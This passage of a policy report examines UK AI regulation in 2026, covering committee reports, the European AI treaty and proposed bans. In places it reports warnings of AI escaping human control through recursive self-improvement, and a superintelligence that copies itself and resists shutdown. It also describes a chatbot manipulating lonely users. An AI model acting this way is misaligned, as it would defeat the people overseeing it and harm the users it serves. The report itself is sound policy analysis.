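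Narayan also wrote an article for The Times. On 16 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to him about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but that his article, which he enclosed, "sets out the Government's approach to AI regulation".

Narayan's letter to Byrne contains the most open wording in the record. He wrote that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. The government would keep examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond to AI, and would keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which presumably includes a dedicated AI law. He therefore defended the current policy, which the human rights committee had asked him to change nine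 days earlier, but left himself room to change it.

He sounded less open to the idea at the Labour conference. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", roughly excessive enthusiasm for AI and excessive fear of it.

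### What the government announced in October

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, gave the most detailed list of measures, most of which were meant to make the country harder to attack.

The government is extending its use of frontier AI to defend its own computer systems. In two pilot programmes, AI helped staff find and deal with 1,352 security vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. This work helps protect privacy, because departments hold people's tax, health and benefits records. But it protects those records from outsiders, and would not help someone whose own benefits office had used their data unfairly.

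The National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI are also working together on plans for what to do if AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan said the government had to be able to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the risks and "support those affected". This is the closest he came to redress in the statement, and he did not explain what the support would be.

The third measure concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said ministers were considering changes to help people identify and report near misses involving AI, organisations reduce shared risks, and everyone learn from incidents. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with more detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections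 against AI cyber threats*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November.

Smith thought the new clause was far too broad. She wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise them if they refused to co-operate. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the Bill. She also complained that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause.

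If Smith is right about its reach, the amendment is hard to reconcile with regulation at the point of use. Ministers would be regulating the developer of a model as well as the company using it, and could act before anyone was harmed. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* shows that Narayan had earlier defended the Bill's "tight" scope by arguing that the failure of essential services could threaten lives. That is a reasonable limit, but it means that ministers already accept duties for developers when the danger is serious enough. The committee could fairly ask why losing your job or your benefits because of a faulty system is not serious enough.

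A new AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the Prime Minister, is responsible for the wider work. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it. In the statement, Narayan gave it the broad task of helping Britain use AI for growth and better public services while staying resilient to the risks. Its direct line to the Prime Minister could help it settle disagreements between departments and spot problems that fall between regulators. Narayan did not mention any enforcement powers, though, or any specific responsibility for human rights. He also promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help check AI companies' claims about their systems.

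Almost all of this is about security. Early on, Narayan mentioned deepfake fraud and "nudification" tools, which make fake naked pictures of real people, but none of his measures dealt specifically with either. He said nothing about discrimination, automated decisions or the human rights report, which had come out four weeks earlier.

It would be unfair to treat this as a refusal to act on those subjects, because Narayan presented the statement as an update on resilience to increasingly powerful AI, and ministers are not supposed to pre-empt a formal reply to a committee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had itself praised the government's "important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security". Even so, Breese describes politicians as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, and ministers had much more to announce that autumn about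 preventing catastrophe.

### Healthcare as a test

Healthcare is probably the best evidence for the sector-based approach. The Health Research Authority reported that in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare and explained how it would implement them across the UK. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate AI medical devices. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after they go on sale and managing them safely while they are in use.

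That is sensible, because an AI device can do well in trials but worse on patients unlike those tested. A new general regulator would take years to learn enough about medicine to run such a scheme. The MHRA and other health bodies are also better placed to deal with Kevin Fong's question about who is responsible when a doctor relies on an AI system that nobody can explain.

But healthcare is unusual because manufacturers have to show that a medical device meets safety and performance requirements before they can sell it in Britain, and an independent body has to check the riskier ones. The MHRA can also take dangerous devices off the market. The committee wants something close to this for high-risk AI in other sectors, though Narayan resisted the comparison when Chakrabarti raised it. The healthcare example therefore supports approval before use as well as specialist regulators.

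Even with these powers in place, the government thought that healthcare needed a special commission, which made 44 recommendations. Sectors with weaker regulation probably need at least as much work. When Onwurah asked Narayan about gaps outside online safety, he did not mention a similar review of AI in hiring, benefits or prisons.

Rules on medical devices also do not cover everything that patients might complain about. The objections to Sarah Meredith's transplant score were about age and the lack of any appeal. Checking that a device is safe and accurate would not address these objections, because a health service could use a perfectly accurate score and still treat some patients unfairly.

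### Who finds the gaps?

According to Computer Weekly, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that Britain regulates AI only incidentally, and not well. There was some support for this in February, when three regulators gave evidence and, as Chakrabarti reminded Narayan, none of them had the power to say that a new AI product should not be used.

Narayan replied that liability after the event, combined with AISI's testing beforehand, was an appropriate starting point. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulators needed more capacity and that ministers would close gaps as they found them. He could also have pointed out that the critics have no proven alternative. Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, said in its press release on the report that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". If he is right, that is some reason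 to fix known problems one at a time.

The government's case is good where a regulator exists and mainly lacks money or skills. It is much weaker for employment, which has no regulator of its own, and for decisions that AI only influences, because giving existing regulators more money or skills would not fill either gap.

If the government waits for complaints before acting, it will also miss some harms. Ministers acted on chatbots because MPs were already discussing them, and Narayan said that meeting bereaved parents had made him want to move quickly. But people do not campaign about a score they have never heard of. Lord Murray told Narayan that campaign groups, rather than the department's own checks, had alerted the government to the discriminatory benefits algorithm.

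The government could test this by doing the analysis that MPs asked for in 2023. Narayan could not speak for other departments in February, but he is better placed to ask them now that he works partly in the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates policy across government. If departments found only a few gaps, ministers could fix them by amending existing Acts. If several departments found the same gaps, such as people not knowing that AI had affected a decision, it would be much harder to argue that each sector should solve the problem separately.

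## Whether to pass a dedicated AI law and ratify the European treaty

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to pass one AI Bill covering every sector, instead of leaving departments to fix gaps in existing Acts as they are found. The Bill would also give full effect to the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. Ministers promised a much narrower bill in 2024 but have not introduced it. Andy Burnham now wants countries to agree on international principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law.

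### How the committee's Bill would work

The committee proposes sorting AI by risk, with "proportionately more demanding obligations" for higher-risk systems and models. Rijo lists its examples of low-risk uses as planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. A company would therefore have few duties for a chatbot that writes party invitations, but probably many if it sold the same chatbot to employers for sorting job applications. The committee's wording covers AI models as well as the systems companies build on them, so a very capable model could count as high-risk before anyone had turned it into a product.

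The Act would contain broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which can be updated more quickly than an Act when the technology changes. This is a good answer to Narayan's worry about "static forms of regulation". For example, Parliament might require that people can understand and challenge important decisions about them, and a code would then explain what a hospital or a bank has to do.

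Codes have different legal force under different Acts. Under the Online Safety Act, a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duties they cover. The equality regulator's statutory codes are weaker. Courts must take them into account where relevant, but breaking one is not unlawful in itself. An AI Bill could copy either model, and companies would probably prefer the certainty of Ofcom's. In both cases, whoever wrote the codes would decide much of what the law meant in practice, and MPs would have less chance to change a code than a clause in a Bill.

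Broad principles also take time to have an effect. Companies' first main safety duties under the Online Safety Act did not apply until March 2025, almost a year and a half after Parliament passed it, because Ofcom had to write the codes first. If an AI Bill followed the same timetable, it might give people little practical help until well over a year after it became law. Ministers who intend to legislate therefore have a reason to start early and to amend existing Acts in the meantime.

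### The narrower bill that ministers promised

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, was more tentative. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, according to Rijo, who quotes the wording from the human rights report. The bills that ministers listed alongside the speech did not include an AI bill.

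In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025 to make AI companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing binding. By June 2025 ministers were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, and had delayed it to a later session of Parliament. There was still no bill when Burnham took office.

Two days after the human rights report came out, ministers seemed to leave room for new law. A government spokesperson said people "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The article was about possible further rules for developers of frontier AI, so the comment was closer to the 2024 promise than to the committee's Bill.

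Breese reports that, at the Labour conference, Narayan argued against a bill on the grounds that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build the most powerful systems anyway. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material, but if it copies other people's work without permission, it risks a civil claim from the owners, though it is unlikely to have committed a crime.

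Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in the UK. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. Even if Narayan is right about the law, his argument counts only against regulating the development of powerful models in Britain, not against rules for the people who use them here.

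Most of the committee's examples involve ordinary uses of AI much less powerful than frontier models, such as OASys, the liver transplant score, the benefits algorithm and the Durham police tool. If the bill ministers promised in 2024 had passed exactly as promised, these systems would have carried on as before. It might have helped with deepfakes, though people can make those with smaller models too.

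Ministers had promised only part of the committee's central demand, although Rijo writes that they had already promised it. The committee's Bill would cover powerful models and prohibit some of them, but it would also cover employers, police forces and hospitals that use simple tools badly. Ministers could therefore keep their 2024 promise and still leave most of the committee's report unanswered.

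### The business committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, nine weeks after the human rights report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also told the government that it needed new law. Liam Byrne chairs the committee, and seven of its eleven MPs are Labour. *Guardrails for growth* concluded that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It praised the AI Security Institute (AISI) but pointed out that AISI depends on companies' goodwill. A company can refuse to let AISI test a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on when AISI disagrees that a model is safe.

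The MPs identified ten gaps, most of them in the state's powers over developers. Officials have no legal right of access to a model and no power to halt its release. Developers do not have to provide safety evidence before release, have an independent body verify their claims, or report incidents afterwards. There are too few controls on how companies train and use models internally, and too few safeguards on irreversible releases, such as open-weight models that anyone can download and keep. Nobody has defined which harms are acceptable. Whistleblowers need more protection, and the rules on liability and redress are inadequate.

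To close the gaps, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought the government might need five approaches together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks,
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm,
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies,
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm, and
- international co-operation, including a convention on AI safety.

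The human rights and business committees both want developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. Both think that people lack proper redress and that voluntary co-operation is not enough. They would also require some checks before release, though the human rights committee would apply them to high-risk uses in general, while the business committee is mainly worried about frontier models.

But their priorities are very different. The business committee's chapter on the ten gaps is fourteen pages long, and its chapter on digital rights is two. The Joint Committee on Human Rights gives AISI about two pages near the end of a much longer report, and has no separate section on whistleblowers, incident reporting or open-weight models. A minister could accept nearly everything in *Guardrails for growth* about frontier AI and still do very little for someone wrongly flagged by a benefits algorithm.

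The two committees also differ on the form of the law. The human rights committee wants a single dedicated Bill. The business committee thinks no single approach is sufficient, and asks for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new legislation would fit together. That strategy could include an AI Bill, but ministers could also meet the request by amending several Acts. Amendments would be easier to reconcile with the sector-based approach, as long as someone first identified which Acts needed them.

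The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also makes an economic case for regulation. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually, and argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Narayan has said much the same about trust. The estimates are a reason to care about trust, but they do not show that an AI Bill would create it or how much of the benefit depends on new regulation.

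The business committee wanted ministers to work on domestic law and an international convention at the same time. It listed the two together, and concentrated on what the government should do at home in the short and medium term. The same day, it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

### International principles first

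Burnham announced in September that he would use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. He explained the plan to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham began with a letter AISI had sent him the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They did not know how far the acceleration would go, but one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They were "highly uncertain", but thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's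 ability to oversee and control it.

De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that governments might get clear evidence of a sharp acceleration only once it was already happening. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If they are right, waiting for proof would be a mistake, and a slow negotiation might be one too.

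Burnham's response was that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in,
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly,
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and
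- AI is a force for good, with uses in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He suggested to Byrne that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He had already spoken to the heads of the leading developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and told MPs that people in the industry were asking governments to intervene. Byrne was pleased with the principles but wondered whether the companies would follow them. He complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

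When MPs asked about an AI Bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers ways to add requirements, but accepted that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government has no timetable for a dedicated law, though Burnham does not appear to have ruled one out.

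According to the same Business Quarter article, the government published its response to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. The article does not quote the response or describe its form, and no other account confirms the claim. The letter that Open Rights Group republished does not disprove the claim, because the signatories wrote the letter three days before the reported publication date.

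The reply is best treated as unconfirmed until the document itself appears. If the article is accurate, ministers have formally restated the sector-based approach, as expected. That would not show whether they had accepted, rejected or merely noted the recommendations on the AI Bill and the treaty.

Downing Street's statement about the session mentions neither an AI Bill nor the human rights report. Burnham's principles barely address the committee's subjects. The second would help governments and the public learn about dangerous models, but it would not help job applicants learn that software had rejected them. The fourth is broad enough to cover discrimination if other countries wanted it to, though Burnham explained it mainly as a way to keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

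The gap between the two agendas is clear at the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on the department. He ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review of the lessons and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. This was a reasonable response to a serious attack, but he announced no similar review of the algorithms that departments use on the public, even though the department's own algorithm was one of the human rights committee's examples of harm.

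### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention already sets out international principles on AI. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted it with help from other governments, including those of the United States and Japan. Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed it for the UK on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The government said at the time that existing laws would become stronger once the treaty took effect in the UK.

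The treaty's general principles include equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and human dignity. The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition could well cover a fairly simple risk score fitted to past cases. A Bill that used the same definition would therefore partly address Narayan's concern about distinguishing AI from linear regression.

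Article 14, on remedies, is the most relevant to the committee's complaints. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that there are records of how it works and how it is used, and that affected people get this information where appropriate. The information must be enough for them to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, governments should try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, where the context calls for it.

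The treaty's words "substantially informed" could make a real difference in Britain because they cover decisions that a human makes mainly on software's advice. The safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 leave those decisions out. This is the clearest gap that witnesses described, and the UK has already signed a treaty that addresses it.

Article 16 requires governments to have a process for assessing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessments should consider the severity and likelihood of harm and the views of people the AI system may affect. Organisations should repeat them as circumstances change and, where appropriate, test a system before its first use. Governments must also consider whether any uses are so incompatible with human rights that they need a ban or moratorium, but the treaty itself bans nothing.

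The treaty's duties are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations directly to companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. If Britain chose the second option, the main obligations would apply to a police force, while an employer using the same kind of software might face only existing employment, equality and data protection law.

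The treaty also excludes national defence entirely. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. Research and development is mostly exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Parliament could still pass a stricter law.

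Campaigners want Parliament to pass a dedicated AI law and ratify the treaty. *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, calls for prompt ratification and one flexible framework covering both public bodies and private companies, with no blanket exemptions for particular sectors. ECNL made a similar case to the inquiry, and the November letter from Open Rights Group and others later opposed such exemptions. Ratification alone would not create that framework, because the treaty lets governments treat companies differently and exempt national security.

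Enforcement is another weakness. Each country must have independent bodies with the powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties on what it has done. But the treaty creates no court, and someone in Britain could not take a breach of it to the European Court of Human Rights. They would still have to rely on British law or the older European Convention on Human Rights.

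### Whether ratification needs new law

Ratifying the treaty would be fairly easy procedurally. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers put the treaty before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum, and can ratify it after 21 sitting days if neither House has voted against it. If only the Lords vote against it, ministers can still ratify after explaining why they think the treaty should be ratified. The Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps voting against the treaty, but neither House has to hold a vote.

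A treaty does not change British law by itself, so the government normally makes any necessary legal changes before ratifying. It is debatable whether any are needed in this case. The treaty requires countries to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, which may be laws, administrative rules or something else, so a government whose existing law is good enough can keep it.

Narayan's comparison of AI with older statistical methods, in his evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, suggests how ministers might argue that existing law meets the treaty's requirements. They could point to the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act and data protection law, which already requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data. They could also name existing regulators as the independent bodies that the treaty requires. The treaty's article on remedies is also limited, applying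 only to the extent that a country's other international obligations require a remedy, and in ways consistent with its own legal system.

This would probably be enough for much of the treaty, but perhaps not for decisions that AI only influences. To comply properly, the government would need to ensure that people could find out enough about the system's role to challenge the result. It could impose this on its own departments through administrative rules and rely on general public law for the challenges themselves. A right that people could enforce in court, and that also covered private employers and banks, would need legislation. An amendment to the 2025 Act might be enough.

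Britain could therefore ratify the treaty without an AI Bill, or with a short one. If the government chose the lighter option for companies and relied on existing regulators, it could ratify and leave most of the sector-based approach as it is. The committee presumably wants a Bill that gives the treaty "full effect" to prevent this. A reply that promised only to ratify would meet part of the recommendation, and the declaration about private companies would show how much of it had been met.

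Apparently no country had ratified the treaty a year after it opened for signature. It comes into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. While the UK is only a signatory, it should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but does not have to carry out the detailed obligations.

### Whether harms inside Britain should wait

Burnham's preference for international agreement makes sense for frontier AI. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that they are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but it could not stop a laboratory in California from using AI to build its successor, or recall an open-weight model already downloaded. If AISI's fears are justified, the countries where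 companies develop these systems will have to act.

The agreement will be hard to reach. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. G20 governments also have very different views on human rights, so any text they all accepted would probably contain little about discrimination or surveillance. A narrow compact on keeping control of powerful AI may be achievable partly because it avoids these subjects.

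The summit is in Manchester in November 2027. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks the timeline could shift dramatically, based on Burnham's first four months in office. Even if the date holds, the summit will come more than three years after the King's Speech. Ministers would then have to draft a bill, get it through Parliament and wait for the codes of practice, and a general election is due by August 2029.

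That is a long delay for problems that don't involve other countries. A British department chooses how to score benefits claims, and British police forces decide whether to use a risk tool. Parliament can regulate both without international agreement. Even if the G20 agreed to all four of Burnham's principles, prisoners would still have trouble correcting their OASys records, and workers wrongly flagged by software would be no better off.

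Some AI harms originate partly abroad. A British employer may unknowingly buy a recruitment tool built on a biased American model, and the person behind a deepfake may be in another country. International co-operation would help with both. But Britain already applies its data protection and online safety laws to foreign companies that serve people in Britain, so a model's foreign origin is not a good enough reason to leave its British uses unregulated.

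Ministers could reasonably worry that if they passed an AI Bill in 2027, they might have to rewrite it after the summit, leaving companies to prepare for one set of rules and then face another. However, the committee's plan for broad principles and adaptable codes would reduce this risk. So would a smaller first step, such as giving people a right to know when AI has substantially influenced a decision about them. The G20 seems unlikely to agree to anything that would make such a right a mistake.

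Ministers could also start by ratifying the treaty that Britain has already signed. It would not control frontier AI, and China has not joined it, so it cannot replace the Manchester Compact. But it contains agreed international principles on the subjects the human rights committee raised, and Burnham has not publicly explained why these are not enough to begin with. According to Business Quarter, he did accept that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the Manchester summit because the technology is moving so quickly. He would need a different argument to justify making people wait if they have already lost their benefits because of an algorithm.

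## Whether to ban some uses of AI and the most powerful systems

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the AI Bill to contain two kinds of ban. One would stop people using AI in certain ways, however simple the software. Rijo quotes the committee's list: "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The other would stop anyone developing or supplying very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. The committee's examples are artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and artificial superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than any person.

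The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its press release that a public consultation would settle the exact list of banned uses. In the release, it did not mention emotional inference or its more radical proposal to ban the most powerful systems.

The committee also says that UK law has no equivalent prohibitions. UK law has no general bans on these uses, but it already makes some of them difficult.

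### Manipulation, emotions and profiling

A subliminal technique influences people without their noticing, for example by flashing an image too briefly for them to consciously see. UK law already bans broadcasters from doing this, and consumer law prohibits misleading or aggressive selling. Neither law would clearly apply to a companion chatbot that learned which emotional appeals kept a lonely user talking. The committee's wording might not apply either, because the user would see everything the chatbot said.

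The European Union had the same problem when it wrote Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists banned practices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* recommended removing the word "subliminal" from the draft. The EU kept the word but extended the ban to techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. As adopted in 2024, the ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A British ban would need similar wording to cover most of the ways AI could manipulate people.

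Emotional inference means using software to guess how someone feels, usually from their face, voice or heart rate. The guesses are often poor. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. An employer who trusted such software could discipline someone who looked bored but wasn't.

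No UK law bans emotional inference outright. Data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data, which are measurements of someone's body or behaviour, but only when an organisation uses the data to identify that person. The strictest rules may therefore not cover cameras used to estimate strangers' moods. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations about the technology and said it had yet to see a version that met data protection requirements. Network Rail was nevertheless testing cameras in stations with Amazon software that estimated passengers' age, sex and mood, according to documents that Big Brother Watch obtained.

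The Ada Lovelace Institute had also asked the EU to add emotion recognition to its bans. Article 5 of the final AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so a lorry company can still use software that warns a tired driver. The ban mostly does not cover shops and railway stations.

Ministers have come closest to a position in a Home Office consultation on police facial recognition, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office asked whether a new legal framework should also cover tools that infer people's emotions or actions. Such a framework would regulate police use of these tools, but it would not help employees or schoolchildren, whom the EU's ban protects.

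In February, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan whether there were areas of life in which machines should not make decisions about people. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data protection law allows large-scale processing only where it is proportionate and fair. He said there were "a number of areas" where it was unlikely to pass this test, but he did not name any. If ministers have a list, they could easily start the committee's consultation by publishing it.

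Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. Banks, insurers and advertisers do this routinely, so the scope of the committee's proposal depends largely on what it means by "inappropriate". Article 5 of the EU AI Act is more specific. It bans social scoring if it leads to people being treated badly without justification or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also bans using biometric data to work out someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or their personality traits.

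The word "solely" leaves many tools outside the EU's ban. OASys, the prison and probation tool, uses people's criminal records as well as their circumstances, and staff carry out the assessments. The Durham police tool also took account of offending history. The EU's ban would probably not cover either of them. The committee will need stricter wording if it wants to prohibit tools like these, but a ban is the wrong solution if it only wants them to be accurate and open to challenge.

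### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The software converts each face into a set of numbers and alerts an officer if the numbers are close enough to those of someone on the list. Police also use retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database for a face from an existing picture, such as a CCTV still.

The police have a reasonable case for live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from scanning more than three million faces, with only ten false alerts. The people the system found included suspects in violent crimes and sex offenders who had broken their restrictions. An officer could not do this by memorising a list of thousands of faces. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals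 since DNA matching" when she launched the consultation.

Civil liberties groups reply that the police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, and that nearly all of these people had done nothing to justify a check and had no realistic way to refuse one. In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said it had heard how uses of AI such as scanning faces in public places without consent affect people's rights.

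There is also some evidence of racial bias. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people, although ten cases are too few for a reliable rate. In December 2025, the Home Office published better evidence from the National Physical Laboratory's tests of a retrospective system. At one setting, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Home Office said it had bought a better algorithm.

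Better software can reduce these errors, but it strengthens the other objection. A system that never made a mistake could identify everyone at a protest, and people who knew this might stay at home.

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, subject to human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges did not rule out the technology, and the force resumed using it under new rules.

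Ministers want the police to use live facial recognition more. In January 2026 they announced an increase from ten to 50 vans with the technology, available to forces across England and Wales. The Home Office consultation was about when the police should be able to use it, who should authorise its use and who should oversee the police. Ministers were therefore offering clearer rules for a practice they intended to expand rather than ban.

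The EU's ban is less absolute than it sounds. Police may use live facial recognition in public places if their national law allows it and it is strictly necessary for:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people,
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

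A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. This resembles a warrant system, and Britain could adopt something similar while still allowing the uses with the strongest security case, such as finding a kidnapper. The police could no longer scan a shopping street for anyone wanted for a minor offence, but the security case for that is much weaker.

This part of Article 5 covers only law enforcement, so copying it would leave another gap. Privacy International (2025) told the inquiry that the supermarket Asda was trialling facial recognition. The group had already signed a joint letter asking retailers not to use it in their stores. The Ada Lovelace Institute had also wanted the EU ban to cover private companies, private spaces and retrospective searches, but the EU adopted a narrower ban.

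Existing British law can sometimes stop a private company from using AI in a particular way. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to check when more than 2,000 employees arrived at work. The company had not shown that this was necessary, since staff could have used cards instead. The order worked much like a ban, but it applied to only one company and came after that company had been scanning people's faces for years.

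### Nudification tools

Ministers support banning some AI tools. In December 2025 they promised to make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. They chose the Crime and Policing Bill, now an Act, to do this. Sharing fake intimate images without consent was already illegal, and creating them became a crime in early 2026. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers also faced "a distinct criminal liability position" over AI that can produce child sexual abuse material.

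A ban on tools designed for nudification might not cover general-purpose chatbots such as Grok, which can also write code and answer questions. In January 2026 people used Grok, which is built into the social network X, to undress women in photographs. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Ministers then had to rely on duties to prevent illegal content and on the new powers to regulate chatbots, as well as the promised ban.

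Still, this is the best evidence of what ministers are prepared to prohibit. They will ban a tool when it causes a specific harm and has almost no good use. Using AI to infer workers' emotions comes fairly close to that standard, if the law makes exceptions for health and safety. Live facial recognition doesn't meet it, because it helps to catch dangerous people. The most powerful systems are even harder to judge by it, since a model that might one day escape control could also help to develop medicines.

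### Sobel's superintelligence bill

When Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, its members did not ask him directly whether Britain should ban very powerful systems. He did not seem to consider the subject urgent, and described the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where delegates discussed long-term risks, as a "very insular, elite conversation".

Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, introduced his own Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, six days before the human rights report came out. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill's text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

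The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. It would also require monitoring and limiting "precursors", the less capable systems that might lead to superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the government would also have a duty to seek an international agreement aimed at a global ban.

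Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He compared such a system to a rogue power inside Britain's data centres that could copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down. His bill is narrower in one respect than the committee's proposal, which also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several leading companies say they are trying to build AGI, so a ban would affect their central plans.

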